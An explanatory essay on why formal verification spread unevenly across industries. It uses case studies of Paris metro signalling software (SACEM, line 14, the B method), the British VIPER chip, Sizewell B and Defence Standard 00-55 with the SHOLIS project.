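# How National and Professional Cultures Shaped the Use of Formal Methods, and What This Means for AI Assurance

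## Formal methods and the possible reasons for their uneven spread

Formal methods are mathematically precise ways of specifying a computer system and reasoning about its behaviour. Engineers write down what the system must and must not do in a language with exact rules, then show by proof or exhaustive analysis that the system, or a model of it, meets that description. This second step is called formal verification. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) dates the field to at least the 1960s, with early work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra on proving programs correct.

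Industry has adopted formal methods unevenly. They became routine in some French rail software, parts of avionics and much of chip design, but most other software goes into use without them. The same logic applies to a program that runs a train and one that runs a payroll, so logic alone cannot explain the difference. People have variously attributed it to regulators, universities, accidents, money and "culture".

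### Testing and proof

A small function might take two whole numbers, each stored in 32 binary digits (bits), and return their average, rounded down. Each input can have 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so the function has 2^64 possible cases, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that tried a billion cases a second would need about 585 years to get through them. Testers therefore try a sample, and they can miss a fault in any case outside it.

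The obvious way to write this function is to add the two numbers and halve the sum. But 32 bits cannot hold a number above 4,294,967,295, and on many machines a larger sum starts again from zero. Given 3,000,000,000 twice, the function returns 852,516,352. Someone who tested it only on everyday quantities would not find the error.

A safer version returns a + ⌊(b − a)/2⌋, where a is the smaller number and b the larger. This is a plus half the difference, rounded down. A short algebraic argument shows that it works for all 2^64 possible pairs of inputs. Since a is no larger than b, the difference is never negative, and half of it is no more than the whole, so the result never exceeds b and fits in 32 bits. And because a + b equals 2a + (b − a), half the sum is a plus half the difference. Since a is a whole number, rounding down half the difference and then adding a gives the same answer as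 rounding down half the sum.

Dijkstra made a similar calculation in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. A machine at his university multiplied 27-bit numbers at 2^14 multiplications a second, so testing every pair would have taken some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He added that size makes this worse, because if a program has N components and each is right with probability p, the whole is right with a probability of roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be right, that is about 37%.

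Hillel Wayne discusses an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying every one. This is impractical for the averaging function only because it would take 585 years. Ter Beek and colleagues stress that testing and proof are complementary: a large set of test runs can show how often something happens, and a proof can establish whether it can happen at all.

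### The main techniques

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the averaging function, it might require the code to return half the sum of every pair of inputs, rounded down, and to change nothing else in memory.

A proof obligation is a logical statement that must be proved before a design or program counts as correct. One example is "If a is no larger than b, and both fit in 32 bits, then the result fits in 32 bits." A large program can produce thousands of these, most of them just as tedious to prove, which is one reason engineers want software to prove them.

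Refinement means developing a program from an abstract specification in steps, and proving each step consistent with the one before. A designer might begin with a set of train positions, without deciding how the computer will store them, then replace the set with a table, and finally write the code that updates the table. An error in a late step makes that step's proof impossible to complete.

In model checking, a tool searches all the reachable states of a model for a violation of some property. For a level crossing, the states might combine the position of the barrier with the position of the train, and the property might be that no train is ever on the crossing while the barrier is up. If the tool finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that leads there, which engineers can replay. The user supplies the model and the property, and the search then needs little help. Its weakness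 is that the number of states can grow very quickly as components are added. Thirty components with two settings each allow more than a billion combinations.

Abstract interpretation automatically analyses every possible run of a program by tracking safe approximations of its values, such as the range in which each number must lie. It would find that the sum in the naive averaging function can reach 8,589,934,590 and warn of an overflow. It might well warn about the safer version too. An analyser that tracks each variable's range separately does not track that b − a must be small whenever a is large, so it cannot rule out an overflow that never happens. Engineers accept some false alarms because the approximation does not miss real overflows.

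Theorem provers, programs that help a person construct and check a proof, can handle systems with infinitely many states, though often only with substantial guidance. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes a general trade-off in which tools tend to do less of the analysis unaided as it becomes more complex. Using formal methods can therefore mean anything from running an automated check overnight to doing years of specialist work.

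### What a proof leaves open

A proof connects two descriptions, the specification and a model of the system. After working on proofs about a British microprocessor, Cohn argued in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that neither the designers' intentions nor the physical chip can be verified, because logic applies only to what people have written down about them.

The specification may therefore be wrong. If an accountant needed the average rounded to the nearest whole number, the function is useless to them even though the proof above is flawless. The model may also be wrong. In a first attempt to turn a circuit diagram into logic, Cohn swapped two line names. Cohn then deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty description, and later found the mistake by unsystematic inspection.

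Proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment. A proof about a processor may assume that nobody resets it halfway through an instruction, and a proof about a braking system may assume that the wheel sensor works. These assumptions appear as explicit conditions in the formal theorem, but Cohn warned that they tend to be left out of informal summaries and advertising.

Formal verification also depends on the tools used. A fault in the proof checker could let a false step through, and a fault in the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, could introduce errors even when the source code is correct. Engineers can reduce these risks by keeping the checker small or by checking the same proof with a second checker, but they eventually have to rely on something they have not checked.

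The philosopher James Fetzer went much further, arguing in 1988 that it is a category mistake to speak of proving a program correct, since running programs are physical things and proofs concern abstract ones. Brian Hayes, who recounts the argument in American Scientist (2002), thought it somewhat beside the point because more mundane difficulties usually stop a software proof long before. For example, in many languages the instruction x = y + 1 looks like an equation, but if x and y name the same place in memory, it also changes y. Anyone proving something about the program has to keep track of every such possibility. Fetzer's objection is best read as a limit on what a proof can support. It doesn't show that a proof about a good model is worthless, just as the fact that steel is physical doesn't make a bridge calculation worthless.

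### Certification and standards

For most software, the developer decides what evidence is enough, but for an aircraft or a signalling system, an authority has to agree. Certification is the authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for use, and assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system.

Authorities require stronger evidence where a failure could do more harm. They set this requirement through integrity levels, which are graded by the possible harm. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four levels. For equipment in continuous operation, the highest corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years, so no test of a single unit could demonstrate it before delivery. For software, the level instead determines how strictly developers must design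 and check their work. Avionics has its own scale, with Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Standards also differ in how much choice they leave developers. A prescriptive standard requires particular methods, such as writing a specification in mathematical notation and proving that the code meets it. A goal-based standard requires developers to show a particular result, such as an acceptably low risk of collision, but lets them choose how to show it. They often do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

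An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule fairly easily, and the rule creates a market for whatever method it names. It can also tie an industry to the techniques that were current when the rule was written. A goal-based rule leaves room for better methods, but the assessor has the harder job of judging an unfamiliar argument on its merits. It also lets a developer omit proof entirely if other evidence will satisfy the assessor. Many standards mix the two approaches.

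### Two ideas of proof, and a usable meaning of "culture"

If an authority or a customer does ask for proof, it may still be unclear what would satisfy them. In *Proof and the computer*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) identified two main conceptions of proof among people who try to verify computer systems. One is formal proof, which Harrison's *Formal Proof* defines as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, usually so that a machine can check it. The other is rigorous argument, the kind of proof that mathematicians ordinarily publish, which leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. MacKenzie suggested that formal proof draws its authority from the discipline of logic, and rigorous argument from that of mathematics.

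The argument about averages was of the rigorous kind. It covered the rounding in half a sentence, which a reader who knows some arithmetic will have accepted. A machine-checked version would have to derive that step from the definition of rounding down, and every other step from something equally basic.

Scholars disagree about how deep the difference goes. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) describes what it calls the standard view, that a mathematical proof is rigorous exactly when someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. The two conceptions would then differ mainly in how much detail the author writes out. Hamami reports that this view is almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians but that philosophers of mathematics have criticised it heavily. Mathematicians seem able to work without a settled answer. Andrew Granville observes in *Proof in the Time of Machines*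 (2023) that most of them ignore the trouble that Gödel's incompleteness theorems made for the foundations of their subject.

A theorem of wide interest attracts expert readers, who may find its mistakes. Few people will volunteer to read several thousand proof obligations about a braking system's software, which is a strong reason to have a machine check them. But a proof checker would not have caught Cohn's swapped line names, because the deductions from them were valid. A person had to look at the description to find the mistake.

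MacKenzie (2003), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, described "cultures of proving" that differ from those of ordinary mathematics and sometimes clash with them. Haigh's *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* reports a related idea from the historian Michael Mahoney, that members of a scientific field share an agenda. This agenda is a consensus about which problems matter, how to attack them and, perhaps most importantly, what counts as a solution.

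"Culture" could be defined narrowly enough to test, as a view shared within a profession or a country of what counts as enough evidence. One group of engineers may be satisfied by a long record of trouble-free service, another by extensive test results, and a third only by a proof. This definition could make the explanation circular. If the only sign that French engineers value proof is that they use it, then their values can't explain why they use it. A cultural explanation needs separate evidence, such as what engineers learned as students or what they accepted from one another before anyone required it.

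### The rival explanations

Regulatory pull is demand for a method that comes from a regulator, a standard or a public customer. If it is the main cause of the uneven spread, formal proof should appear where whoever controls the contract or licence requires it, and should fade when they stop requiring it. Woodcock and colleagues cite an early survey of industrial projects, which found that regulatory support was an important motive for using formal methods.

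A second possible reason is how universities reward researchers and teach engineers. Researchers advance by publishing new results, so they may gain little from spending years on the manuals, stable file formats and versions for other operating systems that a firm needs before it can depend on a tool. Teaching matters too, because engineers seldom choose a method they have never encountered. Haigh recalls the computer scientist Cliff Jones saying that his publisher had warned him against using the word "formal" in a book title because it would halve sales. If this explanation is right, proof should spread where academics have reasons to work with industry and where their students go on to work in it.

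Incidents might also explain the uneven spread. A deadly accident or an expensive recall can very quickly discredit the old way of checking. If this explanation is right, investment in proof should have risen soon after such failures. However, disasters have been rarer than early advocates of proof feared. Most software turned out to work tolerably well without it, a surprise that MacKenzie named the "Hoare Paradox", after Tony Hoare. An industry that has had no serious failure may see no need to change.

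The last explanation is economic. Let L be the loss from a failure, p the chance of that failure without proof and q the chance with it. Proof pays if it costs less than (p − q) × L. If the loss is $100 million and proof cuts the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, a firm could sensibly spend up to $1.5 million on it. L varies a great deal between industries. Cohn noted that an error in a chip can mean manufacturing it again, while an error in a program may need only an edit to the text. It also matters who bears the loss. Ter Beek and colleagues cite an estimate that poor software quality cost the United States at least $2.41 trillion in 2022, but a supplier whose customers absorb most of the damage has little reason to pay for proof. The cost of proof depends on tools and skilled people, so it changes over time.

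These explanations overlap. A regulator may demand proof because its own engineers already believe in it, and an accident may matter mainly because it changes what a firm expects the next one to cost. Comparing countries and industries can distinguish the explanations to some extent. If a national culture is at work, proof should appear in several industries of the same country, including those where nobody requires it. If the culture belongs to a profession, its members should take it with them across borders, and chip designers in California should resemble chip designers in Israel more than they resemble other programmers in California.

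## Paris rail, where the customer required proof

The Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens (RATP), the public operator of the Paris metro, turned to formal proof while trying to fit more trains onto a crowded line. In the early 1980s, trains on line A of the RER, the regional express network, ran two and a half minutes apart. RATP and the French national railways wanted to cut the gap to two minutes, which would raise capacity by 25%. They ordered a system called SACEM, which would brake a train automatically if it went too fast or came too close to the one ahead. SACEM relied on software for safety more heavily than any earlier French signalling system.

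### SACEM, proved after it was written

Bonvoisin (2016) recalls in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that after SACEM's validation stage had ended, trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour that testing had missed. Software experts set out to prove the code correct by hand, using Tony Hoare's technique. For each procedure, they wrote down what had to be true before and after it ran, then proved that the code led from one to the other.

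The certification authorities asked for a further check on these conditions. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994) describes how engineers responded by writing a formal specification of the existing code and deriving the conditions from it. The new conditions were more complete than the old ones. According to Bonvoisin's slides for the same 2016 talk, the work on SACEM exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered full service in 1989.

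The formal work took 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or more than 13 hours a line, according to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. The lead supplier, GEC Alsthom, told them that the hand proofs had found safety-critical bugs but were very cumbersome and had saved nothing on testing. The company thought that specifying and refining the software formally during development could be more efficient.

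### Why RATP could insist

RATP paid for tools to make proof cheaper. It chose the B method, invented by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had worked on SACEM and had earlier begun the Z notation at Oxford. In 1993 RATP began funding Atelier B, an industrial version of the software for B. A presentation by Atelier B (2021) gives the cost as €3 million over five years, in a programme that RATP ran with the French railways and INRETS, a public transport research institute. In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train protection software of Météor, the new driverless line 14.

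The same presentation traces RATP's choice to line D of the Lyon metro, where the automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems. Bonvoisin attributes the choice to SACEM. Neither account mentions an accident, so if incidents influenced the choice, they were a late project and some faults that engineers caught in time.

RATP was well placed to make such a demand. It commissioned the trains and, as Craigen and colleagues note, was also responsible for certifying their safety, so a supplier that disliked the method could not seek approval from a more lenient authority. RATP could also judge the result. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) describes an in-house laboratory, founded in 1990, with 30 staff, half of them engineers and PhDs. The market was also still sheltered from competition. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek,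 Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how European signalling later moved from national railways buying from national manufacturers to open competition. Before that change, an operator could expect to work with the same few firms for decades, which made it worth paying for their tools.

### How the B method works

In B, engineers build a program and its proof together. They start with an abstract machine, which is a module containing variables, the operations that may change them, and an invariant. The invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Dehbonei and Mejia give an example from train protection, where the emergency brake must be on whenever the current speed exceeds the maximum allowed. A safety team first lists such constraints in ordinary language, and the designers restate them mathematically.

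Line 14 used an old railway rule, that only one train may occupy a section of track at a time. A toy version needs one variable, pos, where pos(t) is the section that contains train t. The invariant covers every pair of trains t and u on the line:

if t ≠ u, then pos(t) ≠ pos(u).

The machine has one operation, move(t, s), which moves train t into section s. If no train is in s, it sets pos(t) to s. Otherwise it changes nothing.

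The tool now generates proof obligations. One is to show that the invariant holds at the start, which it does if the line begins empty, because there are no trains to collide. Another is to show that if the invariant holds before move(t, s), it also holds afterwards. If s was occupied, nothing has changed. If s was free, any two different trains are still in different sections. If neither of them is t, both are where they were before. If one of them is t, it is now in s, and the other cannot be there because s was empty. The invariant therefore holds for any number of trains and any length of track.

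Suppose the designer forgets to check that s is free. The tool then requires a proof that pos(u) ≠ s for every other train u, but there is nothing to derive it from. The person working on the proof gets stuck at the case where two trains meet.

Computers do not store mathematical functions directly, so the next step is refinement. The designer might replace pos with an array, who, whose entry for each section holds the number of the train there, or zero if the section is empty. A condition links the two descriptions: who[s] = t exactly when pos(t) = s. If who[s] is zero, the refined operation writes t there and sets the entry for the section that t has left to zero.

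The new proof obligation is to show that if the two descriptions agree before the operation, they agree after it. Under the linking condition, who[s] is zero exactly when no train is in s, so both versions allow the same moves. After a move, both place t in s and leave its old section empty. If a programmer forgot to clear the old entry, who[old] would still equal t although pos(t) = s. The proof would then fail, even though the error would only delay other trains by making the old section appear occupied.

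Real developments go through several refinements. The last is still mathematics, but it is close enough to a program that a tool can translate it into a language such as Ada. Dehbonei and Mejia's version excluded pointers, memory allocation while the program ran and floating-point numbers, all of which make programs harder to reason about.

The toy model has a flaw that none of these proofs would reveal. A real train has length, so it occupies two sections while it crosses from one to the next. The model needs to assign each train a set of sections and require that no two trains' sets overlap.

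### Line 14's figures, and its bugs

RATP opened line 14 in October 1998. The best first-hand account of its software is *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000), which describes RATP's own checks. It reports 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines of B, and 27,800 proof obligations, all proved. It also reports 150,000 lines of Ada for the program and its data together. The usual figure of 86,000 lines of Ada, which appears in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007), probably leaves out the data.

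The effort figures come from *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), a mailing-list post that collected them from published talks and papers. Tools proved most of the proof obligations automatically, and people guided the rest. The post also covers a later B project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. The last row and the counts in brackets are calculated from the post's figures.

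| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Project end | 1998 | 2006 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved interactively | 8.1% (about 2,250) | 3.3% (about 1,440) |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Interactive proofs per person-month | about 317 | about 313 |

Roissy required less proof work from people than line 14, even though its program was nearly twice as long, because the tools left them fewer obligations to prove. People at Roissy did not prove obligations any faster than people on line 14.

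Interactive proof was also a fairly small part of the job. For a later line in New York, Mentré lists 9 person-months each for refinement, interactive proof and functional testing. Formalising the software requirements, which meant writing down precisely what the software should do, took 28 person-months, about half of the total listed.

Line 14 is famous for having had no bugs after proof. Lecomte, who worked for Atelier B's vendor, CLEARSY, reports that none turned up in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or operation, and that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. In RATP's similar but slightly narrower account, Bonvoisin writes that the software never needed modification once it was in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first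 time".

"Almost" may be the right word. RATP's laboratory ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator rather than rely on Matra's proofs alone. Boulanger and Gallardo report that, during development, this parallel effort produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. RATP made sure that the safety-critical anomalies were removed before the final release. Both accounts could be true. Some anomalies may have come from versions whose proofs were unfinished, and others from faulty requirements that the B model reproduced faithfully, but the paper gives only the total. The excellent record in service is due to both the proofs and the tests run by an unusually demanding customer.

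Matra's proofs covered the safety-critical software and replaced the tests of individual modules and of how they fit together. Engineers still tested whether the whole system did what a metro needs. The proofs did not cover the track circuits, optical barriers and train messages that line 14's computers use to work out which sections are occupied.

### When the tender could no longer name B

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, first appeared in 2001, three years after line 14 opened. It highly recommends formal methods at the two highest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and recommends them at SIL 1 and SIL 2. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. Suppliers could still use a process based entirely on tests, as Bonvoisin points out, so Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues go too far in calling formal methods "mandatory"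 under the standard. Its successor, EN 50716, also covers software on rolling stock. It keeps the recommendations on formal methods but puts more emphasis on modelling, including "semi-formal" modelling, in which engineers draw precise diagrams and generate code from them without necessarily proving anything.

European procurement law weakened RATP's position further. When RATP began renewing its older lines in the early 2000s, only Alstom and Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, used B. Naming B in a tender would have shut out their competitors, which the law did not allow. RATP therefore asked for proof by B or by another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", and bidders had to demonstrate the equivalence. Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods.

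The evidence for regulatory pull here is mixed. Once RATP could no longer insist on B, some suppliers did without it, as one would expect if RATP's demand had been driving them. But RATP's own engineers still wanted proof. They bought a tool that could prove properties of software written by other means, and gave it to Ansaldo and Thales, which used it on line 3 and on signalling equipment for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. From 2010 RATP's engineers also did such proofs themselves, with an approach called PERF, although French rules had required an independent safety assessor since 2002. This is some independent evidence that culture mattered, though only the culture of one organisation's safety engineers.

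PERF starts from the supplier's finished code or model. A translator turns it into a standard formal model, and engineers add the safety requirements and assumptions about the surroundings. Train software runs in short repeated cycles, so a proof tool can use induction. To prove a requirement, the tool shows that it holds for the first few cycles and that, whenever it has held for that many cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. If the proof fails, the tool may produce a counterexample for an engineer to study.

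Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed. The first use on a project cost about as much as conventional checking, but rechecking later changes was much cheaper. Replacing validation tests with such proofs cut the total validation workload by roughly 25%. These are RATP's own estimates, and RATP had promoted formal proof for 25 years, but the economic claim is at least specific.

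B was less successful for interlockings, the equipment that keeps a signal at stop until the points on the route are set and the track is free. RATP tried modelling them in B but gave up, partly because the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew and partly because no supplier built interlockings that way. RATP was a determined customer, but it could do little about skills its suppliers lacked.

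### Track data and whole systems

The same software can run many lines if engineers supply it with data on each line's signal and point positions, gradients and train lengths. An error in this data can be as dangerous as an error in the code. On line 14, Matra kept code and data in one B project, and proving facts about the data was very hard because Atelier B's prover was not built for large tables. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) describes how companies then separated the data from the code, so that they could change one without recompiling the other, and had people check the data by hand. Checking 100,000 items against 200 rules usually took more than six months.

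Such a rule might require every signal in an interlocking's territory to be linked to that interlocking. The tables are finite, so a program can try every signal and list the ones that break the rule. RATP commissioned a tool called OVADO that does this for rules written in B's mathematical notation. In a trial on data for line 13, it checked 125 rules in five minutes. A similar tool at Siemens took 17 minutes on a project in San Juan and exposed four false formulas, and Alstom used another for lines in Mexico, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama. These times exclude writing the rules, but people can reuse many of them on the next line and rerun the whole check whenever someone moves a signal.

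RATP also began to prove properties of whole systems. In its Octys train-control system, a train's computer may come from one company and the trackside computer from another. Some of the safety constraints between them rested only on expert review, with no written justification, because the suppliers wanted to protect industrial secrets. RATP worried that a future supplier might misread the constraints. In 2016 it hired CLEARSY to reconstruct the safety argument for them in Event-B, an extension of B that covers equipment and operating procedures as well as software. Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues report that turning informal reasoning into formal proofs often revealed gaps and unstated assumptions.

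They describe a problem like the toy example's in a commercial product, a trackside controller from Alstom. Alstom's B proofs showed that the controller's software matched its specification, but not that the algorithm in the specification kept trains safely apart. Engineers had to build a further model that linked the trains' real positions to the positions the software calculated.

### Proof in other countries

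RATP had asked for proof of the code that would run its trains. Railways elsewhere in Europe have also used formal methods, but often to check specifications and designs. In Austria, Thales and the University of Southampton modelled an interlocking specification, using diagrams that signalling engineers found easier to follow than text. In Germany, Thales and the University of Düsseldorf modelled a new European scheme for running trains closer together. The model exposed more than 30 issues and later ran live with real trains in a demonstration. In Italy, researchers used a model checker on a positioning system for Florence's trams.

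The survey evidence loosely fits this picture. Ter Beek and colleagues report that of 328 research papers on formal methods in railways from 1989 to 2020, 47% used model checking, 19.5% used theorem proving, and only 24% involved industry. But these figures don't measure how much working software anyone has proved in each country, because they count papers, and academics publish far more readily than signalling firms.

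Proof spread outside Europe mostly through French products. GEC Alsthom used B for a small speed-control system in Calcutta in the early 1990s, and told Craigen and colleagues that it saw formal methods as a safety argument for export markets. More than 100 metro lines worldwide now use Alstom's Urbalis 400 system, whose safety-critical software contains B models. Siemens used the line 14 approach on the Canarsie line in New York and concluded that the whole development had cost less than a conventional one would have.

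*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) lists New York's transit authority alongside RATP as a customer that required formal methods, in New York's case for a system-level proof of the Flushing line's new train control. CLEARSY reused much of that work on a second New York project, which halved the effort. Since a public operator outside France made a similar demand, the demand does not depend on being French.

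Evidence from France outside the railways supports the same conclusion. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for CLEARSY and would have liked to sell B more widely, write that it has not spread much beyond rail. Smart-card makers used it where a security certificate required formal models. A project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics produced designs that passed their product tests, but no one adopted the method afterwards, because it was complex and took up the time of CLEARSY's best people. In Lecomte and colleagues' experience, industry adopts formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make a task about ten times faster.

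## British defence and nuclear software, where the state required proof

RATP was a single customer that could judge the proofs it asked for. In Britain, parts of the state tried to impose proof on whole industries, whose suppliers mostly did not want it. In 1986, an advisory council to the Cabinet Office suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

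Some of the expertise already existed. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence (MoD) laboratory at Malvern, had developed tools for analysing programs, and the government's Alvey programme was funding research on formal methods. RSRE was also designing a microprocessor that it intended to prove correct.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

This was VIPER, the microprocessor that Cohn worked on. John Cullyer and two colleagues at RSRE kept the design simple and described it at four levels. The top level set out what each instruction should do, the second described the steps within each instruction, the third showed the chip's main components, and the fourth showed its logic gates. As in refinement, RSRE had to prove each lower level consistent with the one above.

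Cullyer linked the first two levels on paper in three weeks, while Cohn's machine proof of the same link took six months and more than a million steps. The machine proof established less than a buyer might suppose, because both levels used the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit and Cohn could complete the proof without working out what that unit did. Cohn then tried to link the top level to the components, but stopped in 1988, after more than seven million steps, because finishing would have taken much more work. RSRE relied on simulation and on checking cases one by one to link the components to the gates.

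By then VIPER was on the market. New Scientist called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and a small firm, Charter Technologies, bought licences to sell the tools that went with it. In 1989 an American firm developing its own verified processor reviewed VIPER for NASA. The firm concluded that RSRE had simulated the design intensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it. Cullyer wrote "agreed" several times in the margins of a draft of the review.

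Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER to control railway crossings, was threatening legal action, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) circulated in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. In January 1991 Charter sued the MoD, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The MoD contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it. VIPER had sold poorly because it was too slow and simple for many uses, engineers preferred chips whose bugs they already knew, and government policy prevented the MoD from requiring its contractors to use it.

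Nobody had found a fault in VIPER's design, as a defence minister told Parliament that May (Hansard, 1991). Cohn's work had exposed minor errors in the two most abstract descriptions, but the manufactured chips did not contain them, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This meant that the proof had only an informal connection to the chips on sale.

Martyn Thomas, a co-founder of the software company Praxis, defended the claim of proof. He argued that if only fully formal proofs counted, most of mathematics would be unproved. This is a fair defence of rigorous argument, but it doesn't justify the claim about VIPER. The American reviewers had also complained that nobody had shown that RSRE's case-by-case checks covered every case, which a rigorous argument must do even if it isn't formal.

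### Sizewell B, proved after it was written

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system. The American company Westinghouse wrote the software, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification. The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then required formal verification. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that this work ran from January 1989 to 1993, occupied more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line.

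Much of the money went on preparation. Engineers in Britain had to translate two Westinghouse specification documents into mathematics by hand. Translating an ambiguous sentence this way requires finding out, or guessing, what its author meant. The engineers also had to write a program to convert the code into a form that their analysis tool, MALPAS, could read, and work out from the code what should be true before and after each component ran. Conditions derived this way describe what the code does, including its mistakes, so someone must still compare them with what the code was meant to do. The reactor's owner, Nuclear Electric, concluded that projects should plan for such reviews during design wherever possible.

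The structure of code can also make proof difficult. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes a control system whose developers planned to convert the program into a provable language after testing it. Their design tool had let any procedure change any variable. The developers had to alter the code late in the project, progress slowed, and the finished system did not meet its requirements.

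The SACEM engineers in Paris had faced similar problems. RATP's later PERF proofs also started from finished code and cost much less, but they checked only selected safety requirements and used tools about twenty years newer. Proving code after it is finished costs the most when the specification has to be written too.

### The fight over Defence Standard 00-55

The MoD could avoid this problem in its own contracts by requiring formal work from the start. In April 1989, a minister explained that the MoD was writing its own standard because no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 1989). The draft of Defence Standard 00-55 appeared the next month and required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally.

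Several defence companies tried to persuade the MoD to withdraw the standard. According to King, Hammond and colleagues in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, the companies objected that so much formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time. Peter Amey of Praxis remembered a launch event at Malvern where one industry representative after another said that the standard could not work, without suggesting another way to improve software.

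Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, blamed the hostility on a "guru effect", in which managers who wanted advice on a new method asked their best programmers, who owed their status to their skill with the old one. This is a cultural explanation of a sort, and it may account for some of it. But Amey worked for Praxis, which sold formal methods, and suppliers also had practical reasons to object, because the standard would require scarce skills and put their bids at risk. Even RSRE had failed to finish the proof of a deliberately simple chip.

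The MoD issued 00-55 as an interim standard on 5 April 1991. It called for a formal specification, proofs about both the specification and the code, and a check by an independent team. It also called for analysis of the program's timing, memory use and the flow of information between its parts. The standard allowed for exceptions.

### SHOLIS, the first full attempt

The first system built to meet all these requirements was SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current conditions. The MoD made the interim standard mandatory for the project, which began in 1993. Praxis specified the software in the Z notation and wrote it in SPARK.

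SPARK is a subset of the language Ada that leaves out features, such as pointers and recursion, that make programs hard to analyse. Programmers add annotations, including before-and-after conditions like those in the SACEM proofs, and a tool called the Examiner turns these into proof obligations. A second tool proves as many as it can, and engineers work on the rest with a proof assistant. The Examiner can also produce obligations that, if proved, show that a program will never divide by zero or overflow. For (A + B)/2, one obligation is to prove that A + B fits in the available bits, a condition that the naive averaging function violated.

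Praxis carried out about 150 proofs, covering 500 pages, on the Z documents. The most important concerned alarms. The system had to give a warning whenever the sensor readings were outside the limits for a landing, and stay silent when they were inside, since a false alarm could prevent a helicopter from landing safely. Engineers wrote out the proofs as rigorous arguments, and colleagues reviewed them.

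Praxis used machines for all the proofs about the code, which involved about 9,000 obligations. Of these, 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflow, and 3,100 concerned what the program should do. Tools proved 6,800 automatically, which left about 2,200 for people. That was almost as many as on line 14 in Paris, although SHOLIS had only 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements. Praxis proved the whole program free of run-time errors, but proved only the most critical parts correct against the specification.

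SHOLIS took 19 person-years. The proofs took 7% of that, or about 16 person-months, which is modest for work that suppliers had called unrealistic.

Proof was also an efficient way to find faults. Two teams had reviewed the Z specification before the proofs began, yet the engineers doing the proofs found another 50 faults in it. Over the same period, and with similar effort, an independent team analysed the same specification to write about 300 pages of test cases and found four faults. King and colleagues think that trying to prove something forced people to understand it more deeply. In some cases the proof would have succeeded, but while working on it the engineer noticed that the specification required the wrong behaviour. The most common type of fault was an operation that contradicted itself or one of the system's invariants.

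The comparison has limits. The 50 faults were all in the specification, where they took little effort to fix, and nobody had seriously analysed how severe the faults from each phase were. Writing test cases is also different from running them, and Praxis's tests of the complete system were the second most efficient way of finding faults, after the Z proofs. Three of the four people who reported the results worked for Praxis.

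The proofs about the code came after much of the testing and mostly found obscure overflows and similar errors. They also revealed one significant bug, a route through the program that broke a safety invariant. A developer confirmed it by pressing a few buttons on the test installation. Testing found rounding errors, which SPARK's model of arithmetic could not capture, in two critical calculations. Some problems lay outside the formal model. For example, the crew had to be able to replace circuit boards while the system was running, which Z could not describe.

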